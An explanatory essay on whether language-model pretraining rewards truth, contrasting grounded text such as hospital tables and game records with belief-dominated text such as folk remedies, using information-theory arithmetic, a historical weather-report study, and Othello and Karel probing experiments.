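# Grounded and belief-dominated text: where language model pretraining rewards truth

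## Two kinds of training text and the question they raise

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its developers first train it to predict an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles, computer code and data files, and it gets most of its general knowledge from this stage. The collection includes very different kinds of text, such as a weather station's log of thermometer readings and a forum thread where people give their opinions about the weather. The same network has to predict both, and knowing about the weather helps it predict the log, while knowing about the people on the forum helps it predict the thread.

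### How a model learns from text

Language models handle text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. In next-token prediction, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how developers train a model to do this, a stage called pretraining. They start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. They feed it a sequence of text, compute a penalty by comparing its probabilities with the actual tokens, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that sequence more probable. They repeat this across the whole collection of text.

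The penalty, called the loss, is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit at 50 percent and nearly 7 bits at 1 percent. The formula does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence adds as much loss as a true one if the model gave their tokens the same probabilities.

The loss also equals the number of bits that someone with the model would need to store the text, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most of modern AI as a set of methods for harnessing such a compressor, and he wants laboratories to compare their models on this measure. A loss figure applies only to the text on which it was measured. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI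 published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so this result doesn't show how well the same models predict other kinds of text, such as folk medicine.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a recipe, for example, it writes more of the recipe. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, ratings or tasks with checkable results. In a talk recounted in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, described this later stage as "where we communicate to the neural network what we want". In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people's ratings train a reward function, a program that scores answers, which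 is then used to train the model.

Post-training makes it harder to tell where a correct answer came from. An assistant may reject a medical myth because its pretraining data contained the relevant trial results, or because a rater marked down answers that repeated the myth. Base models therefore give clearer evidence of what models learn from prediction alone.

### One illness in two documents

A training collection might contain two documents about influenza. One is a hospital table with a row for each patient, listing age, daily temperature, any drug given, length of stay, and whether the patient was discharged or died. The other is a web page of home remedies, whose writer recommends putting sliced onions in the socks overnight and promises that the fever will be gone by morning.

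The day-four temperature would have been 38.1 whatever the clerk who typed the table believed about influenza. A model can give that number a higher probability if it knows how long such fevers last, how outcomes worsen with age, and whether the drug does anything. On the remedies page, the word "morning" depends very little on influenza itself and mostly on folklore, meaning which cures people pass on and what people usually say they do. The page would read the same even if onions do nothing for a fever, so a model that expected the sentence to end with a statement that onions are useless would have a higher loss.

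The content of grounded text depends mainly on a state of the world, which reaches the text through an instrument, a rule, a count or a running program. Match scores, logs and program outputs are grounded, as is the hospital table. The content of belief-dominated text depends mainly on what its writers believe, whether or not the belief is true. A page that recommends rest and fluids is also belief-dominated, even though its advice is sound. In doubtful cases, a text is grounded to the extent that it would change if the world were different but its writers' beliefs stayed the same. Many documents are a mixture, and a single sentence in a clinical note can combine a measurement with a guess.

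### Where the argument comes from

A remark by Sutskever did much to popularize the idea that predicting text could teach a model about more than text. According to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Sutskever said that text is a "shadow" of causal processes, and that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. Sutskever made the same point in the NVIDIA talk, where he said that a network in pretraining learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", which he called a projection of the world. He also told Patel that a model can only become good at predicting text by grasping "the underlying reality" from which each token came.

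Researchers call an internal representation of the state or rule behind a text a world model if it can be used for more than that text. But the reality that produced a token may differ from the reality the token describes. Sutskever's example to Patel was about people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas he thought a model could work out from what they write. The onion page was written by a person with a belief about onions, so a model that recovers everything behind the page has learned about that person and nothing about fevers.

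Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, argues in his short post that a predictor of human text may need to be more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. To predict the primes, a model that has seen the product must factor it, which for large primes is far beyond any current method, as Yudkowsky grants. His more ordinary examples are the results section of a scientific paper and a news story about the events of a particular day. The scientists ran the experiment and recorded the results, and the reporter heard what had happened, but a model predicting their sentences has neither advantage. Both examples are grounded text in the sense above, and in both, knowledge the writer lacked could still help the predictor.

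Readers on the forum where the post appeared found a gap in its argument. One reviewer objected that the argument is about the training task, while the title and closing line are about the models themselves. Another participant conceded that the lowest possible loss on a task reveals little about the loss a particular system will reach, but he thought the argument still held. The gap is real for grounded text. Knowing how influenza progresses helps a model predict the hospital table, but only experiments can show how much of that knowledge a given network learns.

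### The doctors who do not understand the disease

A later example resembles the hospital table. The newsletter AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* credits it to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Doctors facing a new disease they do not understand record that their patients farm bats, cough, and later run a fever. A model then has to predict what comes after the cough in the next bat farmer's notes. A weak model can rely on "cough" and "fever" tending to occur near each other. To do better, it needs to capture how the disease behaves, which the doctors never knew.

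*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares on the site If Anyone Builds It, works through the prediction of a single word. A patient becomes confused and starts to tremble on the third day of admission, and the report then gives the blood ammonia level. Suppose that the model gives 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal", and spreads the rest over other words. If the word in the report is "normal", the loss by the formula above is about 2.3 bits, compared with about half a bit for "elevated", and training adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made "normal" more likely. The model had to predict from the symptoms a laboratory result that the doctor only had to read.

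These thought experiments leave open how strong the push toward truth is. If the crude association between cough and fever already predicts the notes nearly as well as a theory of the disease would, learning the theory would reduce the loss only slightly. Models of this general design exist. An essay on a student site at Bowdoin College describes Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues trained on over 400,000 patient histories from a British database to forecast a person's illnesses over 20 years. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns that such models generate plausible timelines from past patterns, and that their probabilities may not match what happens to patients until the models are calibrated and audited.

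The bat-farmer story also assumes that the disease is new, so the doctors have no theory of it to put in their notes. With familiar diseases, doctors' theories do get into the notes. The Johns Hopkins Armstrong Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Medicine* (2025) gives the example of a patient who comes to the emergency department with a stroke. If the doctor recognises it, the patient gets an MRI scan and the record carries the right diagnosis. If the doctor mistakes it for a harmless inner-ear disease, the patient often goes home without a scan, and the mistake never shows in the record unless the patient returns to the same hospital and a physician notices the connection and comments on it. To a model that learns from these records, a missed stroke looks identical to a real inner-ear complaint. The same file can hold a scan result, which is grounded text, and a diagnosis,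 which is partly belief-dominated, in the same format.

### What a model takes over from its writers

The Armstrong Institute concludes from cases like the missed stroke that AI systems trained on routine clinical data will reproduce doctors' diagnostic errors, and do so more efficiently. This is the most concrete form of the view that a model of human text inherits human error. The argument depends on information missing from the records, since even a very good predictor can't recover the results of a scan that nobody ordered. A model trained on different records, which include follow-up visits and deaths, might learn more than the doctors knew.

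Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward) and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, holds the view on more general grounds. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but that this is different from having one. He said the models can predict "what a person would say" but not what will happen. Patel objected that next-token prediction is prediction of what comes next, and that the model then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model ought to say, so it is the model's own action and never the world's response to an action.

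Sutton has the stronger argument about a model in use, since its parameters ordinarily stay fixed however a conversation turns out. But Patel is right about pretraining, which compares the model's prediction with the true next token and updates the parameters. Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is weakest for grounded text. The clerk typed what the thermometer showed on day four, so predicting the entry means predicting the reading. The contrast fits the onion page much better.

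Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than either. He describes language models as "stochastic pattern-completion systems" that walk along a graph of transitions between pieces of language, without forming beliefs or models of the world. If he is right, the difference between the hospital table and the remedies page hardly matters, because a model learns only habits of wording from both, though those from the table involve numbers. This claim is about what happens inside networks, so experiments could provide evidence against it.

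People who expect more from prediction reply that training a model to predict text does not determine how it makes its predictions. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of a child who hears a teacher begin "three plus three is". The child can reliably predict the teacher's next word only by adding, and so learns to add. Alexander admits that this oversimplifies how children learn, and the example also assumes that the teacher is right.

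Yudkowsky's post also covers cases where the writer is wrong. He says that GPTs are trained to predict human error, which he distinguishes from imitating it. Someone who knows you well enough might foresee which mistakes you will make. If she were hired to play you on stage, she would make those mistakes without necessarily being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model could predict the onion page perfectly while some other part of it, shaped by hospital tables, represents what onions do to a fever.

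The analogy is less reassuring than it first seems, because the audience still hears the mistakes even though the actress knows better. Both camps can agree that a base model in the middle of a remedies page will go on to promise a cure by morning, because the loss rewards that continuation. They disagree about whether the model can give a more accurate answer in a different context, and whether a plain question about onions and influenza is enough of a change to elicit one.

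If grounded text teaches a model how things are, does the model answer correctly on topics where most writers are wrong? To do so, it must apply what it learned from rows of temperatures to questions in ordinary prose, which is known as transfer. That knowledge must then prevail over the common mistake, which the model also learned, often from far more pages and usually in wording much closer to the question. Test sets such as TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite popular misconceptions, measure only the final answer. A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact and gave the popular answer anyway.

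## What the training loss rewards in each kind of text

The stories of the bat farmers and the blood ammonia report suggest that knowing how the world works can lower a model's loss, but they don't show by how many bits. Information theory, the mathematics of measuring messages in bits, gives a way to calculate this. The calculation starts from a sketch of how a fact gets from the world onto the page, and the sketch is different for grounded and belief-dominated text.

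### Two chains from the world to the page

Let W stand for the state of the world that a statement is about, such as whether onions in the socks shorten a fever. X is the next piece of text, which the model has to predict, and C is its context, meaning everything in the document up to that point. In grounded text, something like a thermometer or a computer program turns W into a record, R, and the text reports the record:

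W → R → X

In belief-dominated text, the writer's belief, B, takes the place of the record:

W → B → X

Each arrow stands for an influence, and W influences X only through B and C, so X is independent of W once you know B and C. For example, if you already know that the writer of the remedies page is convinced that onions work, learning that they don't won't help you predict her next sentence. The influence of W on B can be strong, as with people's beliefs about whether it rained this morning, or weak, as with their beliefs about whether onions work.

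Suppose that a model makes the best possible forecast from the context alone. Its average loss is then H(X|C), the entropy of X given C, which measures how uncertain the next piece of text remains for someone who has read everything before it. A model that also knew W could reach a lower average loss, H(X|C,W). The difference is the number of bits that knowing the world saves:

I(X;W|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|C,W)

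Mathematicians call this quantity the conditional mutual information between X and W given C. *Predictability maximization and the origins of word order harmony* (2024) lists the main properties of mutual information, which is never negative, is zero only when the two variables are independent, and is symmetric. Symmetry means that the bits W saves in predicting X equal the bits X provides about W. An ideal reader could therefore learn most about the world from the same kinds of text in which knowing the world helps prediction most.

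The formula describes an average over many documents. On a single report, knowledge can make the forecast worse, as when a patient with every sign of raised ammonia turns out to have a normal level. The benefit of knowledge also depends on the context. If a hospital table has already given a patient's diagnosis, a model that could have worked it out from the symptoms has no advantage in predicting it when the table repeats it.

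By the data-processing inequality, information about W can't increase along either chain. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a general form of this rule, in which processing a sample of data can't increase the information it holds about the model that generated it. In belief-dominated text, a page therefore can't hold more information about onions than its writer's belief does. Ten thousand such pages won't help either if neither the writers nor anyone they learned from ever compared patients with and without onions.

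The belief chain also allows an exact account. W and B together provide the same amount of information about X whichever of them you count first, a fact known as the chain rule:

I(X;B|C) + I(X;W|B,C) = I(X;W|C) + I(X;B|W,C)

The second term on the left is zero, because W adds nothing for someone who knows B. Rearranging the rest gives

I(X;W|C) = I(X;B|C) − I(X;B|W,C)

Knowing the world reduces the loss by as much as knowing the writer's belief does, minus the reduction that the belief would still give a model that already knew the world. If beliefs follow the facts exactly, nothing is subtracted. If people believe the same things whatever the facts are, the two reductions are equal and knowing the world doesn't lower the loss.

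The data-processing inequality also limits grounded text, which can't carry more information about the world than the observations it is based on. A thermometer stuck at 38 degrees reveals little about anyone's fever. For the same reason, a model that learns from the emergency department's files can't learn from them which strokes the department missed.

Even when a document carries information about the world, a model may be able to predict the text without it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the summary of earlier text that a perfect next-token predictor needs, and shows that anything outside this summary makes no difference to the loss. In its simplest example, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so a predictor can forget everything except the last symbol. Similarly, if fever followed cough equally often in all patients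 in the bat farmers' notes, a model could predict fever from cough alone. A theory of the disease lowers the loss only if the rate varies with something else in the notes, such as how recently the patient handled bats, and the theory accounts for that variation.

### The onion question in numbers

Suppose the onion question has a yes-or-no answer, and the true answer is "no". Suppose also that trial records give the correct answer 95 percent of the time, and that 80 percent of folk writers say "yes" whatever the truth is. Both figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

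A model that doesn't know the answer gives each word a probability of 50 percent and has a loss of 1 bit on every record. A model that knows the fact and how reliable the records are gives "no" a probability of 95 percent. Its loss is 0.07 bits when a record is right and 4.32 bits when a record is wrong, which averages to 0.29 bits. Knowing the fact therefore saves 0.71 bits per record. The remaining 0.29 bits come from mistakes in the records, which can't be predicted from knowledge of onions.

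The best forecast for folk statements is 80 percent "yes", which gives an average loss of 0.72 bits. That forecast would do just as well if onions worked, so knowing that they don't does not reduce the loss. A model that put 95 percent on "no", the true answer, would have an average loss of 3.47 bits, because its loss would be 4.32 bits on each of the four statements in five that say "yes".

| Forecast | Average loss on a trial record (bits) | Average loss on a folk statement (bits) |
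|---|---|---|
| 50% "no", 50% "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% "no", 5% "yes" | 0.29 | 3.47 |
| 20% "no", 80% "yes" | 2.22 | 0.72 |

Real folk beliefs probably depend a little on the truth. Suppose that 90 percent of folk writers would say "yes" if onions worked, compared with 80 percent if they didn't. For a model that initially assigns equal probability to both possibilities, learning whether onions work would save about 0.014 bits per folk statement, about a fiftieth of what it saves on a record.

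If the two sources are mixed and nothing in the text tells them apart, the best single forecast matches the overall share of each answer. If a tenth of the statements are records, 27.5 percent of all statements say "no", and the model should favour "yes" even though nearly all the records say "no". "No" becomes the likelier answer only when records make up more than 40 percent of the statements. That threshold rises with the share of folk writers who say "yes", from about 18 percent if 60 percent do to 50 percent if 95 percent do. In practice a trial report rarely looks like a remedies page, and a later section covers how models use such cues to tell sources apart.

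The amount of text from each source matters even when a model can tell the sources apart. In a collection with 100 records and 10,000 folk statements about onions, learning the fact saves about 71 bits in total. Learning that folk writers say "yes" four times in five saves 0.28 bits per statement, or about 2,800 bits. A network with room for both will learn both. If it has room for only one, training favours the folklore, which saves about 40 times as many bits.

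A model can learn W only from text, which is easy when a question has many records. After one record with the answer "no", a model that treats records as 95 percent reliable should give "no" a probability of 90.5 percent in the next one. Its average loss on later records is then 0.31 bits, close to the minimum of 0.29. The model can get this close by remembering the answer, without understanding fevers. But in a hospital table, each patient appears only once, and no other row contains that patient's day-four temperature. The model has to predict it from what it learned about other patients, so a general understanding of how fevers develop can lower the loss where memorization can't.

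### From program output to folklore

Most kinds of text fall between the trial records and the onion page. The table below orders them roughly by how closely they follow the world, from most to least.

| Kind of text | What mostly settles the content | Where belief gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Program outputs | A rule applied to an input | Which runs people choose to post; outputs that a tutorial writer typed without running the program |
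| Match scores | A count under the rules of the game | Referees' judgement calls; the opinions in the match report around the score |
| Sensor logs | An instrument | Where someone put the sensor; rounding; guesses that fill gaps |
| Laboratory results | An instrument, once somebody orders the test | Which tests doctors order; which results get into print; invented values |
| Case notes | Observations mixed with a diagnosis | The doctor's theory, which also guides what the doctor looks for |
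| Diaries | What the writer noticed | What seemed worth writing down; memory |
| Prices | A trade at a particular moment | Traders' expectations about the future |
| Polls | A count of answers | Who replies and how the question is worded; the answers are themselves beliefs |
| Reviews | An experience and an opinion of it | Who bothers to write; earlier reviews; fake reviews |
| Folklore | Other people's statements | Almost everywhere, through copying |

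Program output comes closest to a pure record chain. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. People put the moves on the internet, but to predict them as well as possible, a model would have to play chess at Stockfish's level. The post suggests thinking of the internet as written by the whole universe, with humans doing the typing. It also describes why some people expect a human ceiling. They argue that nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no text contains it and a model has no need to learn it. They are right about the genome, because learning a fact lowers the loss only if the fact leaves some trace in the text.

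Rounding is a mild way for a record to lose information. A clerk who writes temperatures in whole degrees instead of tenths loses at most log2(10), or 3.3 bits, per reading, and the numbers still track the patient's temperature. But if the clerk prefers some numbers to others, the record also reflects that preference. If 38.0 appears in a table far more often than 37.9 and 38.1, a model can predict the excess only by learning the clerk's preference.

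A summary can also lose most of the detail and still keep everything relevant to one question, in which case statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the example of measurements that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), for which the sample average is sufficient. If temperatures on a ward follow a normal distribution with a known spread, their average contains everything the readings reveal about the ward's typical temperature, but nothing about which patients got worse.

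Selection does more damage, because results can mislead as a group even when each one is accurate. Suppose that 20 teams test onions, which do nothing, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. On average, one team will find a benefit. If journals print that result and reject the other 19, the published table accurately records what one team measured, but a model that learns to predict published tables learns that onions work. In terms of the chains, someone's belief about which results are interesting now comes between R and X.

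A thousand sites carrying the same report of an onion trial still provide only one observation. After training on enough copies, a network can memorize the wording, and knowing about onions then no longer reduces its loss on the remaining copies. Folklore is largely copied from one teller to another, so the number of pages that repeat a story is better evidence of how far it has spread than of whether it is true.

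You can't tell from its format that data was invented. Someone who makes up a fever chart fills in a hospital table with what he thinks fevers look like, and a model that predicts the chart well has learned about his beliefs. The more accurate those beliefs are, the less harm the chart does, and a careful forger who knows medicine may even teach the model something true.

Whether a poll or a price is grounded text depends on what one wants to know. The statement "sixty percent of adults think onions help a fever" is grounded text about adults and belief-dominated text about onions, and knowing the folklore helps a model predict the sixty. A share's closing price is an exact record of a trade, but traders set it according to what they expect the company to earn. They lose money when they are wrong, so their beliefs are probably more accurate than those of people who write about home remedies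 and lose nothing.

Reviews are usually based on a real meal or hotel stay, but customers who loved or hated it are more likely to write one, and some reviewers never went. Diaries are also selective, because people record what they find worth mentioning. If a diarist records every hard frost but no ordinary days, the entries are accurate, but together they make the winters seem colder than they were.

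### Five centuries of German weather reports

Text in this middle range can carry little information about the world, as a study of historical weather reports shows. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, used passages from chronicles, newspapers and official weather records dating from 1500 onwards, most of them in German. Each passage came with a temperature index for the month it described, from −3 for the coldest months to +3 for the warmest, relative to the local norm. They tested how well various programs could estimate the index from the text.

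Historical climatologists produce this index with a method that Christian Pfister introduced in 1984. They turn the descriptions in old documents into points on the scale and calibrate it on periods that also have instrument readings. For the sixteenth century, then, the "true" value is itself an expert judgement based on such documents.

The researchers trained their simpler methods on 4,022 passages from before 1850 and tested them on 502 from 1900 to 2022. The method that correlated best with the index uses only the words that occur in a passage. Its correlation was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. GHisBERT, a language model trained from scratch on historical German, scored −0.02, essentially no correlation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given no examples, also reached 0.32, on a slightly smaller set of passages, but its predictions were off by 1.72 points on average,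 compared with 0.90 for the word-based method. With three similar passages and their index values in the prompt, Gemini's correlation rose to 0.41 and its average error fell to 1.44.

If two quantities are jointly normal with correlation r, their mutual information is ½ log2(1/(1−r²)) bits. By this formula, correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 correspond to roughly 0.08 and 0.14 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing how warm the month was would reduce the loss on a whole passage by about that much, compared with 0.71 bits for a single word in the onion records. The estimate is a minimum, since a better reader might find more information in the same words. It is also approximate, because the index has only seven points and so can't be exactly normal.

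Some of Gemini's worst errors show why the link is weak. It rated July 1983, one of the warmest months on the scale, at about −1 based on a report of a flood, which is good evidence of rain but not of heat. Other errors came from misreading. Given a report of an ice jam in January 1942, a month with an index of −3, it predicted +2.5, although the ice clearly indicated cold.

The study's main claim is that the models' errors change with the date of the text. The researchers gave 702 passages from 1500 to 2000 to six models: Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one model each from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All six models' predictions grew warmer relative to the index as the passages became more recent. The increase ranged from 0.13 points per century for Claude to 0.34 for Gemini. The trend explains only 1 to 5 percent of the variation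 in the errors.

The paper also states that every model switches from predicting too cold before 1800 to too warm afterwards, but its figures for Claude do not fit this pattern. Claude's average error was almost exactly zero throughout the nineteenth century, 0.2 points too warm from 1900 to 1949, and half a point too cold from 1950 to 2000.

Another doubt about the trend is that the researchers drew equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months for each of the five periods before 1900, but not for the 402 passages from the twentieth century. A different mix of months in those passages could shift the average error without any change in how the models read. The earlier passages alone still support the trend. From the sixteenth century to the second half of the nineteenth, all six models moved 0.6 to 1.0 points in the warm direction.

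The cause is less certain. Creanga and Dinu favour the explanation that the models apply a present-day assumption of warmth to the past. To test this, the researchers removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and ran four of the models again. The trends barely changed: Gemini's went from 0.344 to 0.354 points per century, and Claude's from 0.129 to 0.124. But the texts kept their old spellings, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), which a model could use to recognise the period. Also, if the models assumed the same warmth for every century, all the predictions would be warmer but there would be no trend. The researchers mention other possible causes, such as a change over the centuries in what people called a severe frost.

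When a text only loosely determines the answer, the reader has to fill in the rest from elsewhere. In this case, whatever the cause, six models from different companies filled it in with errors that leaned the same way. The study tested assistants reading a text, so it doesn't measure what pretraining on such chronicles would teach. The small number of bits is more relevant to that question.

### What a limited learner reaches

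The losses above are those of an ideal forecaster, but a real network has a limited size and can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued in reply to Yudkowsky's post that knowing which behavior would minimize the loss reveals very little about what a system will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because they would gain enormously from succeeding, but the size of the prize is no evidence that they can. A model has to use its limited resources where they reduce the loss most.

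Kulveit then divided a writer's mistakes into random and systematic ones. Random mistakes would rarely be worth learning to predict. For systematic mistakes, he argued, the simplest method is often to imitate the process that led to them. This is a serious problem for the comparison with an actress who knows better than her character. A model could predict the onion page by combining sound medicine with an understanding of people who reject it. But a crude rule that someone with a fever tries a remedy and feels better by morning would predict the page about as well and take up much less room in the network.

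The gap between the formula and a real learner is clearest in factoring. In Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, each product comes before its factors and determines them. An ideal forecaster would therefore have no loss on the factors, and I(X;W|C) would be zero. But a model that can't factor has to spread its probability over an enormous number of primes, so its loss on a 300-digit first factor is close to 1,000 bits. The formula gives the value of a fact to a forecaster with unlimited computation. It leaves out the value, to a limited forecaster, of being able to work something out from the context.

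In the later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant replied to Kulveit that the lowest possible loss matters less than whether a model that already predicts as well as a human could still lower its loss by getting better. On many kinds of text, the participant argued, it could. Kulveit agreed that the text-prediction task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. He objected to the post's comparison of the difficulty of the task with the difficulty of being a human, which he thought had no clear meaning.

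The reply is easy to check for the onion records. A model that raises its probability of "no" from 50 to 60 percent reduces its average loss by 0.23 bits. Further increases help less, and going from 90 to 95 percent saves only 0.02 bits. A model with limited capacity therefore gains much more from getting the answer roughly right than from refining it, and the capacity needed for refinement could save more bits elsewhere.

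A small test in AGI Friday fits this pattern. Its author asked an old Llama model from Meta how many faces each half of a cube has when the cube is cut in two. The model answered three, half of the cube's six, but each half has six faces. The author reports that newer models get this right. Halving the number presumably works on many questions about halves, so a model would learn it early, and reasoning about the geometry does better only in cases like this one. This is a single question put to an assistant, but it shows the kind of simple rule that a weaker model can rely on.

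The reply also depends on the assumption that small adjustments can lead to a better forecast, which is often true. A model that learns only that fevers usually fall after a few days already predicts the hospital table better, and it can learn about age or the drug later. Factoring offers no such gradual path, since a half-learned method produces no correct digits. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) showed that this problem arises in practice. They found tasks on which ordinary next-token training fails to produce an accurate predictor, and proposed training on several tokens at a time instead.

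However, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that training on the next token is a powerful way to learn structure that spans longer stretches of text, even with common types of network. The proof covers patterns in the text whatever their source, so it applies to the plot of a folk tale as much as to the course of a fever.

What a model learns also depends on its size. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, the page from If Anyone Builds It that contains the ammonia example, grants that a very small model might never learn to write more than medical-sounding gibberish. It argues that larger models have gone further, based on tests that compare them with doctors.

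Recent measurements suggest that current networks are still some way from the lowest possible loss. In the OpenAI figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham examined, log-perplexity (the average loss per token) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If the loss were already close to its minimum, it could not have started falling so much faster. Code is unusually well suited to such gains, though, because much of it has to obey strict rules to run.

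A low loss also doesn't determine how a model will behave on text outside the collection. Two networks can make the same predictions on every hospital table and remedies page in the collection, and so have the same loss, but give opposite answers to a plain question about onions that appears in neither. To find out what a network has learned from records, researchers have to test the network itself. They have done this most thoroughly with board games and computer programs, where they know the true state behind every line of text.

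## What models learn from games, programs and measurements

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The usual record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed discs, not which discs changed colour, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal must work out the position from the list.

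In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same general type as ChatGPT on such lists. The network, Othello-GPT, started with random parameters. Each move in its input was an arbitrary symbol for one of the 60 squares a player can choose, and the input did not show that the squares form a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

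The moves determine the position, so working out the position helps only a forecaster with limited computation, as with the factoring list. Suppose 32 squares are empty, 8 of them are legal moves, and each legal move is equally likely. A model that knows only which squares are empty has a loss of 5 bits on the next move, compared with 3 bits for a model that has worked out the legal moves.

In new games, the first version's top-rated move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the untrained network. The championship version's top-rated move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time. To check for memorization, the researchers trained the network again without any game that opened with a move to C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

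### Reading and editing the hidden board

Legal moves alone don't prove that the network keeps track of a board. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues trained probes, small programs that take a network's internal activity as input, to guess whether a particular square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2 percent when it used the activity of an untrained network, which still carries some information about the moves.

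A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then checked whether the network's forecasts fitted the new position, counting an error for each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for its original forecasts. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59. No game record could have contained those positions, so the network must have computed the legal moves from its internal board.

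In the version trained on random games, the squares that affected a forecast were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while in the championship version many other squares mattered too. The rules limit a champion's moves, but he chooses among the legal ones according to what he thinks will win. In that sense a championship record is partly grounded and partly belief-dominated, and the network seems to have learned something about both parts.

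The probes that worked were small neural networks, so the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe may itself have computed the board from a stored list of moves. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, could hardly do that, but the linear probes in the first study were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. In those terms, Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network doesn't need separate rules for black and white.

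The more recent *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared a linear probe with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. That board already resembles the real one, because many squares are empty or still hold the disc that a player first put there. With the "mine" and "yours" coding, the probe got 99 percent of squares right and closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The network therefore computes the colour changes. After a player had no legal move and had to pass, its top forecast was legal 98.67 percent of the time, compared with 99.94 percent overall. The lists don't mark passes, although the moves already played determine when they happen.

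The network computes the board less tidily than people do. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the accepted two-step account, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons found that the first step looked like a collection of local rules of thumb. One neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the internal board toward assigning B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. It does this even when B4 or C4 isn't the opponent's, and later layers correct the mistake. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

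Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games. After training on 2 million random games, the models made illegal moves between 7.6 and 16.6 percent of the time. With the full set of 20 million, the rate fell below 0.1 percent for all seven. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate ranged from 2.8 to 6.2 percent, though it should have stayed below 0.2 percent if the second move were as easy as the first. Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' internal representations closely match one another, and they consider this stronger evidence than probes that the models learned the board. But models that had learned the same rules of thumb might match too, so the editing experiment still seems the better evidence.

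### Programs and the states between their lines

Every computer program is a new set of rules, unlike Othello, whose rules are fixed. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and picks up or puts down markers. Each of their 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of input and output grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 commands that turns each input grid into its output grid. The examples never included the grids produced partway through a program.

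A network of 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token of these examples. Given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five in 92.4 percent of cases. Probes applied to the network as it wrote predicted where the robot would be at that point in the program, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The combined accuracy for these three predictions was 63 percent with a linear probe and 82 percent with the strongest probe. Like the disease in the story of the bat farmers, the robot's states shape the text without appearing in it.

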